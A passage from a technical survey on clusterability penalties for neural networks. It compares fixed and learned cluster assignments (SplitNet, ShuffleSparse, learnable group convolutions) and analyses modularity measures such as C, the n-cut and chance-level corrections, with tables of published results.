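SplitNet is closer to a clusterability penalty, because its goal is groups with no connections between them. Kim and colleagues learn the feature and class assignments along with the weights. The result is a tree-shaped network whose branches handle different groups of classes and use separate features. A related patent application, *Electronic Apparatus and Method for Optimizing Trained Model* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2018), starts from a trained network and describes the memberships as "split variables" that accompany a block-diagonal weight matrix.

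Learning the groups of classes could matter more than learning the groups of hidden neurons, because the symmetry argument does not cover output neurons. If a fixed assignment put two similar classes in separate clusters, each cluster would have to learn the features they share. SplitNet can put such classes in the same cluster, and reordering the hidden neurons would not do this.

### Learned permutations over a fixed pattern

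The remaining design fixes where non-zero weights are allowed and learns the order of the neurons. *SHUFFLESPARSE* (Tyagi, Young and colleagues, 2025) uses it to make sparse networks more accurate. Graphics processors run a sparse layer faster if the non-zero weights follow a regular pattern, such as blocks or diagonals. These patterns restrict which neurons can connect, and a good order reduces the resulting drop in accuracy.

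A layer with weight matrix W and input x computes WΠx, where the permutation matrix Π changes the order of the inputs. A permutation matrix has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere, so gradient descent cannot adjust it directly. During training, the method replaces it with a soft matrix M, whose entries are fractions and whose rows and columns each add up to 1. A penalty then pushes M towards a true permutation:

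$$R(M) = \sum_{\text{rows}} \left(\|r\|_1 - \|r\|_2\right) + \sum_{\text{columns}} \left(\|c\|_1 - \|c\|_2\right)$$

‖·‖<sub>1</sub> is the sum of the absolute values, and ‖·‖<sub>2</sub> is the square root of the sum of squares. A row with a single 1 contributes 0 to the penalty, while a row split evenly between two positions contributes 0.29. The penalty's strength starts at zero and rises gradually, so M can move between different orders before it is forced into one.

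One training step goes as follows:

1. Run the network with the current weights and soft matrices.
2. Add the penalty for each layer to the task loss, and update the weights and the soft matrices.
3. Adjust each M so that its rows and columns again add up to 1.
4. If a layer's R(M) has fallen below a threshold, replace M with a permutation and freeze it.

The program finds this permutation with the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, which picks one entry from each row and column so that their sum is as large as possible. Taking the largest entry in each row instead could put two neurons in the same position.

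Some sparse-training methods also move the allowed weights every so often, and they continue to do so after the order is frozen.

In a vision transformer with 90% of the targeted weights removed, R(M) fell steeply and then levelled off. The layers reached the threshold at very different times, and earlier layers generally took longer. The penalty forces each layer towards a single order and the program then prevents further change, so these results do not show that the orders would have settled by themselves.

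### Learned, random and unchanged orders

Tyagi and colleagues compared learned orders with no reordering and with random orders fixed at the start of training. This is close to comparing learned assignments with arbitrary fixed ones. The table gives the accuracy of the vision transformer on ImageNet, averaged here over five sparsity levels from 60% to 95%.

| Sparse-training method | No reordering | Random order | Learned order |
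|---|---|---|---|
| SRigL (same number of inputs per neuron) | 75.54% | 75.50% | 75.86% |
| PixelatedBFly (blocks) | 73.93% | 73.91% | 74.11% |
| DSB (blocks) | 73.83% | 73.85% | 74.00% |
| DynaDiag (diagonals) | 76.06% | 76.05% | 76.39% |

A random order made almost no difference, as expected from the symmetry of hidden neurons. A learned order added 0.2 to 0.3 points. The standard deviations between runs were only about 0.01 points, which is surprisingly small for ImageNet training, so the gains may be less certain than they look.

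The paper's headline figures overstate the benefit of learning the order. Tyagi and colleagues report that it reduced DynaDiag's average gap to the best unstructured method from 1.92% to 0.97%, but the accuracies in the same table imply a reduction to only 1.48%. The reported gaps for the other three methods with learned orders are also too low.

The effect was much larger in pretrained language models. There the weights stayed frozen, and the method learned only how to order them for a pruning pattern that keeps two of every four consecutive weights. The next table shows average accuracy on four language tasks. All the pruned versions use Wanda to choose which weights to remove.

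| Model | Before pruning | Original order | Random order | Learned order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 52.07% | 39.38% | 36.83% | 45.56% |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 49.74% | 39.92% | 31.96% | 44.53% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 54.36% | 41.66% | 35.58% | 45.82% |

Learned orders recovered between a third and a half of the accuracy lost to pruning. This result and the vision results support the prediction that a learned assignment helps most when neurons already have distinct roles.

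Random channel orders did worse than the original order in all three models, by up to 8 points. This is hard to explain if the original order carries no information, because a random order should then do about as well. The original order may reflect some structure, such as the division into attention heads. In GPT-2 Medium, trained from scratch with SRigL at 90% sparsity, a random order also lowered average accuracy on five tasks from 33.6% to 27.8%, even though perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, barely changed (55.69 instead of 55.66). The advantage of learned over random orders in language models may therefore partly reflect a problem with the random versions.

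### From permutations to clusters

ShuffleSparse imposes sparsity instead of penalizing cross-cluster weights. Weights outside the pattern are always exactly zero, so the experiments measure accuracy under that restriction and do not test how well a penalty would separate a network. Even the block patterns may not divide a layer into k clusters, because the blocks can connect many different groups of neurons. Each layer also learns its own order, so the groups need not continue from one layer to the next.

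The soft matrix M could serve as a soft cluster assignment that keeps the clusters balanced. Suppose a layer of 64 neurons has four fixed blocks of 16 positions, one for each cluster. The probability that a neuron belongs to a cluster is the sum of its entries in M over that cluster's block. Since every column of M sums to 1, every cluster has an expected size of 16, so the neurons cannot all collapse into one cluster.

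The penalty doesn't need a full permutation to define clusters, though. M has 4,096 entries and distinguishes between positions inside the same block, which C doesn't depend on. In ShuffleSparse, the soft matrices added about 21% to the memory needed to train the vision transformer at 90% sparsity. A membership matrix for the 64 neurons that M permutes has only 256 entries. Requiring each row to sum to 1 and each column to sum to 16 would guarantee the same balance, and decoding the matrix into hard labels is still an ordinary assignment problem.

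## Which approach separates the network more cleanly?

No published study seems to compare fixed and learned assignments under the same clusterability penalty, so it is unclear which leaves less weight between clusters. The closest evidence comes from networks with no connections between groups of channels. When the channels were interchangeable and the groups were the same size, contiguous groups gave almost the same accuracy as learned ones. Learned groups did clearly better in some other networks, but those comparisons also changed things other than the cluster assignment.

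### Squared and absolute leakage

Published scores cannot be ranked directly, partly because C squares the weights and the n-cut does not. Converting between them requires an assumption about how the weights are distributed. Suppose there are k equal clusters, every weight inside a cluster has size 1, and every cross-cluster weight has size r. For each weight inside a cluster there are k − 1 cross-cluster weights, so

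$$C = \frac{1}{1 + (k-1)r^2}, \qquad \text{absolute leakage} = \frac{(k-1)r}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

The absolute leakage is the share of total absolute weight that runs between clusters. Under these assumptions, it equals the n-cut divided by k.

Golechha and colleagues report C = 0.966 for Pythia-70m with four clusters, but cross-cluster weights still make up about 25% of the absolute weight. The first formula gives r = 0.11, so each cross-cluster weight is about a ninth as large as a weight inside a cluster, but there are three times as many cross-cluster weights. The next table gives the same conversion for other scores with k = 4.

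| C | Squared leakage (1 − C) | Size of a cross-cluster weight (r) | Absolute leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (chance) | 75% | 1.00 | 75% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 0.58 | 63% |
| 0.90 | 10% | 0.19 | 37% |
| 0.966 | 3.4% | 0.11 | 25% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 0.06 | 15% |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 5% |

Real weights vary in size, which can change the result a lot. If a 64 × 64 matrix has 1,024 weights of size 1 inside its clusters, 36 cross-cluster weights of size 1, and zeros elsewhere, C is again 0.966, but the absolute leakage is only 3.4%.

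A published n-cut is also not enough to work out C. Filan and colleagues' tagged networks had an n-cut/k of 0.73 on MNIST before pruning, with k = 12. If we treat the network as one large matrix, this corresponds to C = 0.61 when all cross-cluster weights are the same size, and to C = 0.27 when only a quarter of them are non-zero and those are as large as the weights inside clusters.

Neither measure is always the better guide to how much the clusters interact. In the Pythia example, a neuron could have 16 inputs from its own cluster and 48 from the others. If the inputs vary independently around zero, the cross-cluster inputs contribute 3.4% of the variance of the neuron's sum, which matches the squared leakage. If all the inputs are equal and all the weights are positive, they contribute 25% of the sum, which matches the absolute leakage. ReLU outputs are never negative, so many small weights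 can add up to a sizeable signal. Deleting the cross-cluster weights and measuring the loss of accuracy avoids choosing between the two measures.

### The clusters used for scoring

Scores also depend on which clusters they are computed on. Golechha and colleagues calculate C for the contiguous blocks that their penalty acted on, while Filan and colleagues ignore the original assignments and look for new clusters in the trained network.

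Searching for clusters raises C even when the weights have no cluster structure. Suppose the outputs of a 64 × 64 matrix of independent, normally distributed weights are divided at random into two equal clusters. If each input then joins the cluster to which it has more squared weight, C rises from 0.50 to about 0.57. Choosing the output labels as well would raise it further. This may account for part of the 0.6 that Golechha and colleagues found with two clusters in their ordinary CIFAR-10 network. A learned assignment scored on its own final labels has the same advantage over arbitrary fixed labels. The effect is smaller in wide layers. With 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs, choosing the input labels adds less than 0.02.

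A search can also make a well-separated network look worse than it is. Filan and colleagues' eigenvalue penalty encourages a split into at most four pieces, but they computed the n-cut with 12 clusters. Suppose a network consists of four equal, disconnected pieces with no structure inside them. Dividing each piece into three equal parts at random cuts two thirds of the weight attached to each part, so the n-cut is 12 × 2/3 = 8. The penalized networks scored 8.93 before pruning, which doesn't show how cleanly they split into four.

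Finally, the scores cover different parts of a network. The n-cut for a multilayer network includes every weight matrix. Golechha and colleagues' count of affected connections suggests that the penalty in their CIFAR-10 network covered a single 64 × 64 matrix, which holds about 1.5% of the network's 271,424 weights. Separating such a small part probably reduces accuracy less than separating the whole network would.

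### The closest comparisons

The table below lists the comparisons from earlier sections that come closest to comparing fixed and learned assignments. Only the first two rows come from research on clusterability, and the tagged start in the second row is not a penalty.

| Task | What varied | Measure | Result | Main confounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly image classification (Golechha and colleagues) | Arbitrary or gradient-based clusters, both fixed | C | The early advantage of gradient-based clusters did not last | No final scores; no labels changed during training |
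| MNIST (Filan and colleagues) | Tagged start or eigenvalue penalty, each against ordinary training | N-cut, 12 clusters | Unpruned: 13% lower with tags, 11% with the penalty. Pruned: 35% and 23% | Different network sizes and images; the penalty reduced accuracy after pruning |
| Regression, MNIST and a grid world (Liu, Nainani, Soligo and their colleagues) | Neuron swaps on or off | Loss after pruning, circuit quality, isolation | No gain in pruning, an uncertain gain in circuits, more isolation under weak penalties | Distance penalties; few networks in the first two studies |
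| ImageNet and language tasks (Tyagi and colleagues) | Learned or random order | Accuracy at equal sparsity | 0.2 to 0.3 points higher from scratch, 9 to 13 points higher in pruned language models | Fixed sparse patterns instead of k clusters |

In the second row, the tagged start seems to separate the network more cleanly than the eigenvalue penalty does, and the difference is larger when each network is compared with shuffled copies of itself. The next table gives the average n-cut of the shuffled copies minus that of the trained networks, so positive numbers mean the trained networks were separated more cleanly.

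| Method | Pruned | Gap with ordinary training | Gap with the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged start | No | 0.14 | 1.35 |
| Tagged start | Yes | 0.30 | 3.45 |
| Eigenvalue penalty | No | 0.02 | −0.79 |
| Eigenvalue penalty | Yes | 0.32 | 0.80 |

Fixing the groups before training produced a more clusterable arrangement than penalizing eigenvalues throughout training. However, the networks with fixed groups were much larger, with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, and having more spare neurons may have made the groups easier to keep. The eigenvalue penalty also doesn't use cluster labels, so its result is weak evidence about how well learning labels explicitly would work.

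### Learned channel groups with equal sizes

Group convolutions, which connect only channels in the same group, allow a fairer comparison. If each channel is treated as a neuron, C is 1 for that layer throughout training, whichever groups the designer chooses. Comparing groupings therefore measures accuracy when separation is forced, not how far a penalty would separate the network. However, a grouping that preserves more accuracy at C = 1 should also make high values of C easier to reach.

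*Differentiable Learning-to-Group Channels via Groupable Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2019) reports the most controlled of these experiments. This is a different team from the one that developed the structured sparsification method. They started from ResNeXt, an image classifier whose 3 × 3 convolutions have 32 groups each. Their version learns both the number of groups in each layer and which channels belong to each group.

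A mask of zeros and ones determines which channels may connect. The method builds it from a few on-off gates:

1. Each gate stands for a 2 × 2 matrix. An open gate gives a matrix of ones, and a closed gate gives the identity matrix, which has ones only on its diagonal.
2. The Kronecker product, which replaces each entry of one matrix with a scaled copy of another, combines these small matrices into the full mask.
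3. The program multiplies the convolution weights by the mask and calculates the loss.
4. Gradient descent updates the weights and a continuous number behind each gate. The gate is open if its number is zero or above.

Opening a gate doubles the size of the groups and halves their number. With eight channels and three gates, opening two gates gives two groups of four. All groups in a layer have the same size, so one large group cannot form alongside smaller ones. A separate term keeps the total number of allowed connections within a limit, which rules out opening every gate.

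The gates also severely restrict which channels can be grouped together. A layer with 128 channels has seven gates, and dividing it into 32 groups of four requires exactly two of them to be open, which allows only 21 possible groupings.

Zhang and colleagues then trained an ordinary ResNeXt from scratch, using the number of groups that each layer had learned. The two networks had the same group sizes and number of weights, but the ordinary one used contiguous groups that never changed. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet. The larger budget allows as many connections in the grouped layers as the original ResNeXt has, and the smaller budget allows a third as many.

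| Network | Budget | 32 groups in every layer | Learned numbers, learned membership | Learned numbers, contiguous groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-50 | Larger | 77.9% | 78.4% | 78.3% |
| ResNeXt-50 | Smaller | 77.9% | 78.0% | 78.0% |
| ResNeXt-101 | Larger | 79.1% | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| ResNeXt-101 | Smaller | 79.1% | 79.5% | 79.5% |

Learned membership added at most 0.1 points, which is within the variation between runs. Three ResNeXt-101 networks with different random gates scored 79.9%, 79.8% and 79.6%. Nearly all of the improvement over the original networks came from the number of groups in each layer.

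The symmetry argument predicts this. In each ResNeXt block, the grouped 3 × 3 convolution sits between two ungrouped 1 × 1 convolutions, which can absorb any reordering of the channels. Every membership with the same group sizes therefore allows the same functions, so only the sizes can affect the best attainable loss.

Freer learning might still help, since the method had too few memberships to choose from to move individual channels between groups and escape a local minimum. But if arbitrary contiguous groups had made training much harder, the values in the last column should have been lower.

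### Learned channel groups with free sizes

The results look very different in *Fully Learnable Group Convolution for Acceleration of Deep Neural Networks* (Wang, Kan and colleagues, 2019). Each input and output channel has its own membership probabilities, much like a soft assignment, but at every step the method puts each channel in its most likely group and sets all weights between groups to zero. It updates the memberships using only the classification loss, with approximate gradients calculated from the softmax probabilities.

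The table compares this method with standard group convolutions, which divide the channels into equal groups before training. In each row, both versions have the same reported amount of computation and number of weights.

| Network and task | Groups | Error, fixed groups | Error, learned groups | Reduction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, face verification | 2 | 1.19% | 1.18% | 0.01 |
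| ResNet-50, face verification | 4 | 1.22% | 1.18% | 0.04 |
| ResNet-50, face verification | 8 | 1.70% | 1.27% | 0.43 |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 2 | 6.04% | 5.89% | 0.15 |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 4 | 6.64% | 5.84% | 0.80 |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 8 | 7.51% | 6.91% | 0.60 |
| CondenseNet, ImageNet | 4 | 29.0% | 25.3% | 3.7 |

The first two differences are negligible, amounting to at most three of the face test's 6,000 pairs of photographs. The ImageNet difference is far too large to be due to chance in the choice of test images. Taken at face value, it suggests that fixed groups can greatly reduce accuracy.

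Wang and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to assigning channels in advance. Other features of the networks could explain much of it.

**Fixed groups can stop information from passing between parts of the network.** In the ResNet-50 experiment, every 1 × 1 convolution is grouped, and the 3 × 3 convolutions process each channel separately. If all layers use the same contiguous blocks, information from different blocks is not combined until the final classifier. With eight groups, the network amounts to eight narrow networks up to that point. The learned version chooses groups separately for each layer, so information can pass between groups. Wang and colleagues note that standard groups do not communicate, and that an earlier architecture, ShuffleNet, solved this by shuffling the channels. A fixed random grouping in each layer might therefore have recovered much of the accuracy without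 learning the groups, but they did not test one.

For interpretability, an analyst would want fixed assignments, because their clusters continue through the network. This continuity lowers accuracy, and learned assignments lose less accuracy by giving it up.

**Some channels are not interchangeable.** CondenseNet passes the outputs of many earlier layers to each later layer. A contiguous block of inputs can therefore hold only channels from a certain depth, so some groups get simple early features and others get more processed ones. Swapping an early channel with a late one changes the network's function, so the symmetry argument doesn't apply. Wang and colleagues cite a similar explanation, that the inputs have an intrinsic order or are unusually diverse.

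CondenseNet's own method supports this reading. It learns which input channels each group uses but fixes the output channels, and its error was 26.2%. Of the 3.7-point difference in error, 2.8 points came with learning the inputs and only 0.9 with also learning the outputs. This split is approximate because CondenseNet also removes connections in stages.

**The learned version may have kept more connections than the fixed one.** Its groups within a layer can differ in size. Two equal groups keep half of the possible connections, but if one group takes three quarters of the inputs and three quarters of the outputs, the share rises to 9/16 + 1/16, or 62.5%. The loss doesn't penalize this imbalance, and extra connections usually help classification, so training favors gathering channels in one group. The reported weight counts match the fixed version's in every row, which suggests that Wang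 and colleagues calculated them from the number of groups instead of counting the remaining connections. Some of the gain could therefore come from a mild form of the one-cluster collapse.

These results are consistent with the ResNeXt experiment. Arbitrary labels did little harm where ungrouped layers on both sides made the channels interchangeable, but more where the channels had distinct origins or where fixed labels also kept the groups apart through many layers.

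### Starting from a trained network

If the symmetry argument is right, the benefit should be larger when the weights already have a pattern, and Tyagi and colleagues' results fit this. Their results also held when the strength of the permutation penalty varied by a factor of ten.

*Patching Weak Convolutional Neural Network Models through Modularization and Composition* (2022) provides another test on trained networks. Its method, CNNSplitter, divides a trained image classifier into one module per class. An evolutionary search selects which convolution kernels each module keeps, handling them in groups to make the search easier. The experiments compared random groups with groups based on kernel importance.

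With random groups, the method failed on two simple networks because accuracy fell too far. It worked on two residual networks, but less accurately than with importance-based groups. On one of the simple networks, trained to recognize house numbers, the recombined modules reached 25.1% accuracy with random groups. With importance-based groups they reached 92.0%, even though that search started from a random point instead of the method's usual, better-informed one.

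This supports the view that groups should fit the existing weights, but CNNSplitter is only loosely comparable to clusterability penalties. Its modules keep or discard each group as a whole, and it does not try to reduce the weights between groups. Its groups also stay fixed during the search, so the result supports choosing groups based on the network, but not necessarily updating them afterward. For fine-tuning, an analyst may get most of the benefit by clustering the trained weights once and then keeping the labels fixed.

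### A controlled experiment

A small multilayer classifier for MNIST or Fashion-MNIST would be enough to test the two designs properly. The penalty −λC would apply to the matrices between hidden layers, with one label per hidden neuron. Leaving the first and last matrices unpenalized keeps the hidden neurons interchangeable. All clusters should have the same size, so that learning the labels cannot lower the penalty by changing cluster sizes. Comparing widths of 32 and 256 would show whether spare neurons affect the result.

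Each condition should use the same initial weights and the same order of training examples:

1. **Arbitrary fixed labels.** Divide each layer into contiguous blocks.
2. **Fitted fixed labels.** Cluster the weights just before the penalty begins, then keep the labels.
3. **Learned labels, discrete.** At regular intervals, swap neurons between clusters whenever this raises C.
4. **Learned labels, gradual.** Train soft assignments in which every cluster has the same expected size.
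5. **Random swaps.** Make as many swaps as in condition 3, at the same times, but choose the neurons at random.
6. **Transferred labels.** Take the final labels from condition 3, return to the initial weights, and train again with those labels fixed.

The fifth condition checks whether swaps help merely by disturbing training. The sixth is similar to the ResNeXt test. If the sixth condition does as well as condition 3, the benefit comes from the labels themselves. If it does no better than arbitrary labels, the benefit probably comes from being able to change the labels during training.

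Every condition should be run both from random weights and from a network that has finished ordinary training. The trained networks should be fine-tuned for both short and long periods, to test whether any advantage of learned cluster assignments shrinks as training continues. Pythia-70m would be a good model to test next, since Golechha and colleagues' result with fixed blocks provides a reference point.

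Using the same λ for every condition would be unfair, because learned labels can raise C without any change in the weights. The experiment should instead try a range of λ for each condition, plot C against test accuracy, and compare the curves at the same loss of accuracy, for example half a percentage point. The range should include weak penalties, because at λ = 40 all conditions might end up too close to C = 1 to show a difference. Training time should also be reported, because learning an assignment adds to it. Tyagi and colleagues' method took 1.23 times as long as training an ordinary dense network, even at 95% sparsity.

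Before scoring, the analyst should rescale the neurons in a standard way, as Filan and colleagues do. The analyst should then score each network twice. The first scoring uses the labels from training, or the most likely labels if assignments are soft. The second uses clusters that a separate algorithm finds in the final weights, with the same k and cluster sizes. Both should include C, the n-cut, and the accuracy after deleting all cross-cluster weights.

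If a network trained with fixed labels scores much better on the clusters found afterwards than on those labels, it has a cleaner division than the one the penalty imposed, and the labels were a poor fit. If it scores much worse on the found clusters, the clustering algorithm has missed a division that exists, and published n-cuts may understate how separate such networks are. Shuffled copies would show how much of the score on the found clusters comes from the search itself.

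About ten runs per condition should be enough for the small networks. The n-cuts of Filan and colleagues' five pruned MNIST networks had a standard deviation of only 0.049. If penalized networks vary as little, ten runs per condition would usually be enough to detect a difference of about 0.06, less than 1% of the n-cut.

If the symmetry argument is right, conditions 1 to 4 should produce nearly the same curve in wide networks trained from scratch. If condition 3 clearly beats condition 2 during fine-tuning, that would be the best reason to keep moving neurons between clusters after the first clustering.

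## How does the number of clusters change the result?

A penalty with more clusters has to suppress more of the weights, but separation stayed high in a test on Pythia-70m, where C fell only from 0.983 with two clusters to 0.946 with eight. The test does not show how much the extra clusters reduce performance. In a learned assignment, k is only an upper limit on the number of clusters, because some can become empty. Clusters can also become unequal in size, and either change can raise C without separating anything.

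### Chance levels

If an analyst divides a layer's input neurons at random into k equal clusters, the input neuron at one end of a weight has the same cluster label as the output neuron at the other end with probability 1/k. On average, 1/k of the squared weight therefore lies inside clusters, whatever the weights are, so the chance level of C is 1/k.

If the output clusters are also equal in size, 1/k of the connections lie inside clusters, and a fixed assignment suppresses the other 1 − 1/k. The table applies this to a matrix between two layers of 64 neurons.

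| k | Chance level of C | Share of weights suppressed | Inputs left for each output neuron | Weights inside each cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 50% | 32 | 1,024 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 75% | 16 | 256 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 87.5% | 8 | 64 |

For the same λ, raising C from chance (1/k) to 1 also lowers the loss more when k is larger. The reduction is λ(1 − 1/k), which at λ = 40 is 20 for two clusters and 35 for eight.

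To compare scores across different k, an analyst can correct for chance:

$$C_{\text{corr}} = \frac{C - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

The corrected score equals 1 minus the ratio of the average squared cross-cluster weight to the average squared weight in the whole matrix. It is 0 at the chance level and 1 when every cross-cluster weight is zero.

### Pythia-70m with two to eight clusters

Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-70m with five different numbers of clusters. For each number, the table gives the score, the corrected score, and the typical size of a cross-cluster weight relative to a weight inside a cluster. The last column uses the conversion from the previous section, which assumes that weights of the same kind are equal in size.

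| k | C before fine-tuning | C after two epochs | Corrected C after two epochs | Relative size of a cross-cluster weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.601 | 0.983 | 0.967 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.240 | 0.966 | 0.954 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.211 | 0.963 | 0.954 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.161 | 0.955 | 0.946 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.120 | 0.946 | 0.939 | 0.09 |

As the number of clusters rises from two to eight, C falls by 0.037 and the corrected score falls by 0.028, so about a quarter of the drop in C comes from the lower chance level. Each k has only one score, with no measure of variation, so small differences, such as the one between four and five clusters, may be noise.

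Whether the remaining drop means worse separation depends on how separation is measured. Cross-cluster weights are slightly larger at k = 8 than at k = 2 relative to the average weight in the matrix, but smaller relative to the weights inside clusters, because the eight-cluster network concentrates its weight in fewer positions. However, the eight-cluster network has seven cross-cluster weights for every weight inside a cluster, while the two-cluster network has only one. If all cross-cluster weights in a network are the same size, and all weights inside its clusters are the same size, the share of absolute weight between clusters rises from about 12% at k = 2 to 39% at k = 8.

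Before fine-tuning, only the two-cluster score is clearly above chance. The original model may have little structure when divided into more than two clusters, or the clustering algorithm may have missed it. The version of the algorithm that Golechha and colleagues print has no step for matching input cluster labels to output cluster labels, which could lower C. They do not say whether the scores before fine-tuning come from this algorithm or from arbitrary blocks.

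### The missing cost of extra clusters

Golechha and colleagues do not report the language-modelling loss for any of the five values of k, so the eight-cluster model may predict text as well as the two-cluster model, or much worse.

The missing figures matter because the eight-cluster network is probably also well separated when divided into fewer clusters. The clusters are equal contiguous blocks, so merging neighbours turns eight into four or two. If the remaining cross-cluster weight is evenly spread, the eight-cluster network has C = 0.954 when divided into four and 0.969 when divided into two. The networks trained with four and two clusters reached 0.966 and 0.983. Eight clusters would be the better choice for an analyst who wants small parts to study, unless they made the model worse.

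Golechha and colleagues used k = 4 in most of their other experiments, a value they say they chose arbitrarily. They recommend choosing k according to the task, possibly after trying several values. They write in their conclusion that circuits become smaller "with more modules", but they measured circuits only in networks with four clusters.

Golechha and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect simpler networks. A ReLU neuron is either on or off for a given input, so a layer of 64 neurons has up to 2<sup>64</sup> on-off patterns. For a layer split into four separate clusters of 16 neurons, they add up the patterns of each cluster and get only 4 × 2<sup>16</sup>.

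That sum is the number of patterns an analyst would have to consider when studying one cluster at a time. It does not limit the whole layer, because patterns in different clusters can occur in any combination, so the clusters' counts multiply. For example, suppose each output neuron receives only an input of its own and turns on when that input exceeds 1. If the inputs vary freely, all 2<sup>64</sup> patterns can occur, even though the layer can be perfectly clusterable with k = 64. The loss of connections is a more direct reason to expect worse performance, since each output neuron can use only 1/k of the inputs.

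### Empty and unequal clusters

When the assignment is fixed, k determines how many weights the penalty suppresses, but a network that learns its assignment can reduce that number by changing the clusters. Merging two clusters can never lower C, because weights already inside a cluster stay inside and the weights between the two merged clusters now count as inside too. In a layer with no structure, merging two of four equal clusters on both sides raises C from 0.25 to 0.375. At λ = 40, this lowers the loss by 5 without changing any weights.

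Clusters can also drift apart in size while all of them stay in use. If cluster c contains a share p<sub>c</sub> of the input neurons and q<sub>c</sub> of the output neurons, the chance level is

$$C_{\text{chance}} = \sum_{c=1}^{k} p_c\,q_c$$

If four clusters contain 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of the neurons on both sides, the chance level is 0.49 + 3 × 0.01 = 0.52, more than twice the 0.25 for equal clusters. Correcting with 1/k would then give a matrix with no structure a score of 0.36. Replacing 1/k with the chance level for the actual sizes solves this when the weight is spread evenly over the neurons. Otherwise, the shares should be of squared weight rather than neurons, as in the balanced score C<sub>adj</sub>.

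The formula also suggests a lighter balance constraint. If all the p<sub>c</sub> equal 1/k, the chance level is 1/k regardless of the output clusters. Keeping the clusters equal in size in every second layer would therefore hold the chance level at 1/k in every matrix, while cluster sizes in the other layers could vary. Inactive neurons could still make the weight uneven across clusters.

An analyst should report how many clusters a learned assignment really uses. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, calculate an effective number of clusters from the share r<sub>c</sub> of neurons in each cluster:

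$$k_{\text{eff}} = \exp\left(-\sum_c r_c \ln r_c\right)$$

Empty clusters add nothing to the sum. Four equal clusters give exactly 4, and the unequal clusters in the example give about 2.6.

Tests on graph clustering show that learned assignments can produce far fewer clusters than the data contains. Neocosmos and colleagues generated graphs of about 1,000 nodes with 10 or 20 true clusters. Without their constraint on the minimum number of clusters, the methods they tested found about the same number in both cases, even when the loss included a balance term.

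Part of the reason is that modularity tends to merge small clusters, a problem known as its resolution limit. C<sub>adj</sub> would do the same. Suppose two clusters each have 1% of a layer's squared weight on both the input and output sides. Merging them raises C<sub>adj</sub> if the connections between them carry more than 0.02% of the layer's total, which is only about 1% of the two clusters' own weight. With eight equal clusters, the threshold is 12.5% of the two clusters' own weight, so the limit matters much less when k is small.

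### The number of clusters used for measurement

The analyst also has to choose k when measuring a trained network. Filan and colleagues normally used 12 clusters, and they checked this choice by also measuring pruned multilayer networks using 2, 4, 7 and 10 clusters. They trained ten networks each on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with and without dropout, and compared each network with 320 shuffled copies.

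The table shows the average n-cuts on MNIST. A positive percentage means the trained networks were more clusterable than their copies. The row for 12 clusters comes from the main experiment, which used five networks per condition and 50 copies of each.

| Clusters measured | N-cut, no dropout | N-cut of copies, no dropout | Reduction, no dropout | Reduction, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.330 | −0.9% | −2.8% |
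| 4 | 2.000 | 2.042 | 2.1% | 9.8% |
| 7 | 4.556 | 4.710 | 3.3% | 10.4% |
| 10 | 7.137 | 7.397 | 3.5% | 9.9% |
| 12 | 8.880 | 9.183 | 3.3% | 9.7% |

The raw n-cut rises with the number of clusters, k, since k clusters of equal volume in a graph with no structure have an n-cut of about k − 1. The comparison with shuffled copies hardly changes between 4 and 12 clusters. Across both datasets, 37 of the 40 networks were more clusterable than all their copies at k = 4, all 40 at k = 7, and 39 at k = 10, but none were at k = 2. Filan and colleagues conjecture that their results hold for any k that is neither too small nor close to the number of neurons.

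They do not explain the failure at k = 2, but the network's layered structure may be the cause. Every edge joins neighbouring layers, so a two-way split can put the early layers in one cluster and the late layers in the other. Suppose the first weight matrix has a total strength of 2, each of the three matrices between hidden layers has a total strength of 1, and the small last matrix is negligible. These proportions are roughly right for common initial weights. Cutting between the first and second hidden layers then gives two clusters of volume 5 with a strength of 1 between them, so the n-cut is 1/5 + 1/5 = 0.4.

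This is close to the measured values of 0.31 to 0.33. Shuffling the weights within each matrix would not change the n-cut of such a split, which would explain why the trained networks and their shuffled copies scored almost the same. The n-cut at k = 2 may therefore measure how weakly the early and late layers are connected, not whether clusters run side by side through the network.

The number of clusters used to measure the n-cut should match the number that the penalty encourages. Filan and colleagues penalized the second, third and fourth eigenvalues, so measuring the n-cut at k = 4 instead of 12 would have tested their penalty more directly. The second eigenvalue may also reflect the split between early and late layers, so part of the penalty may not have encouraged parallel clusters.

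### More clusters or sharper clusters

A regularizer can raise a clustering score by creating more clusters or by making the existing ones more distinct. Lange and colleagues tested this for dropout, L1 and L2 regularization, none of which is a clusterability penalty. They analyzed 249 MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. They grouped neurons with similar responses to inputs or similar effects on outputs, so the groups need not match clusters in the weights.

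The score was modularity (Q), which rises with the number of clusters even when separation is perfect. For k equal, completely separate clusters, Q is 1 − 1/k, so going from two clusters to four raises the maximum from 0.5 to 0.75.

Lange and colleagues found that dropout raised Q more than L1 or L2 regularization did, while the number of clusters changed little. They had predicted that dropout would lower Q by spreading each function over many neurons. They attribute the increase to neurons in the same cluster becoming near-copies of each other, perhaps so that one could replace another that dropout had switched off. The results of Filan and colleagues fit this explanation, since dropout increased clusterability relative to shuffled copies of the network by a similar amount at every k from 4 to 12.

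A clusterability penalty could behave differently because it acts directly on the weights. Reporting both the effective number of clusters and the corrected C would show which had changed. An analyst would have to check separately whether the neurons in a cluster were duplicates, because neither figure measures that.

### Ways to choose k

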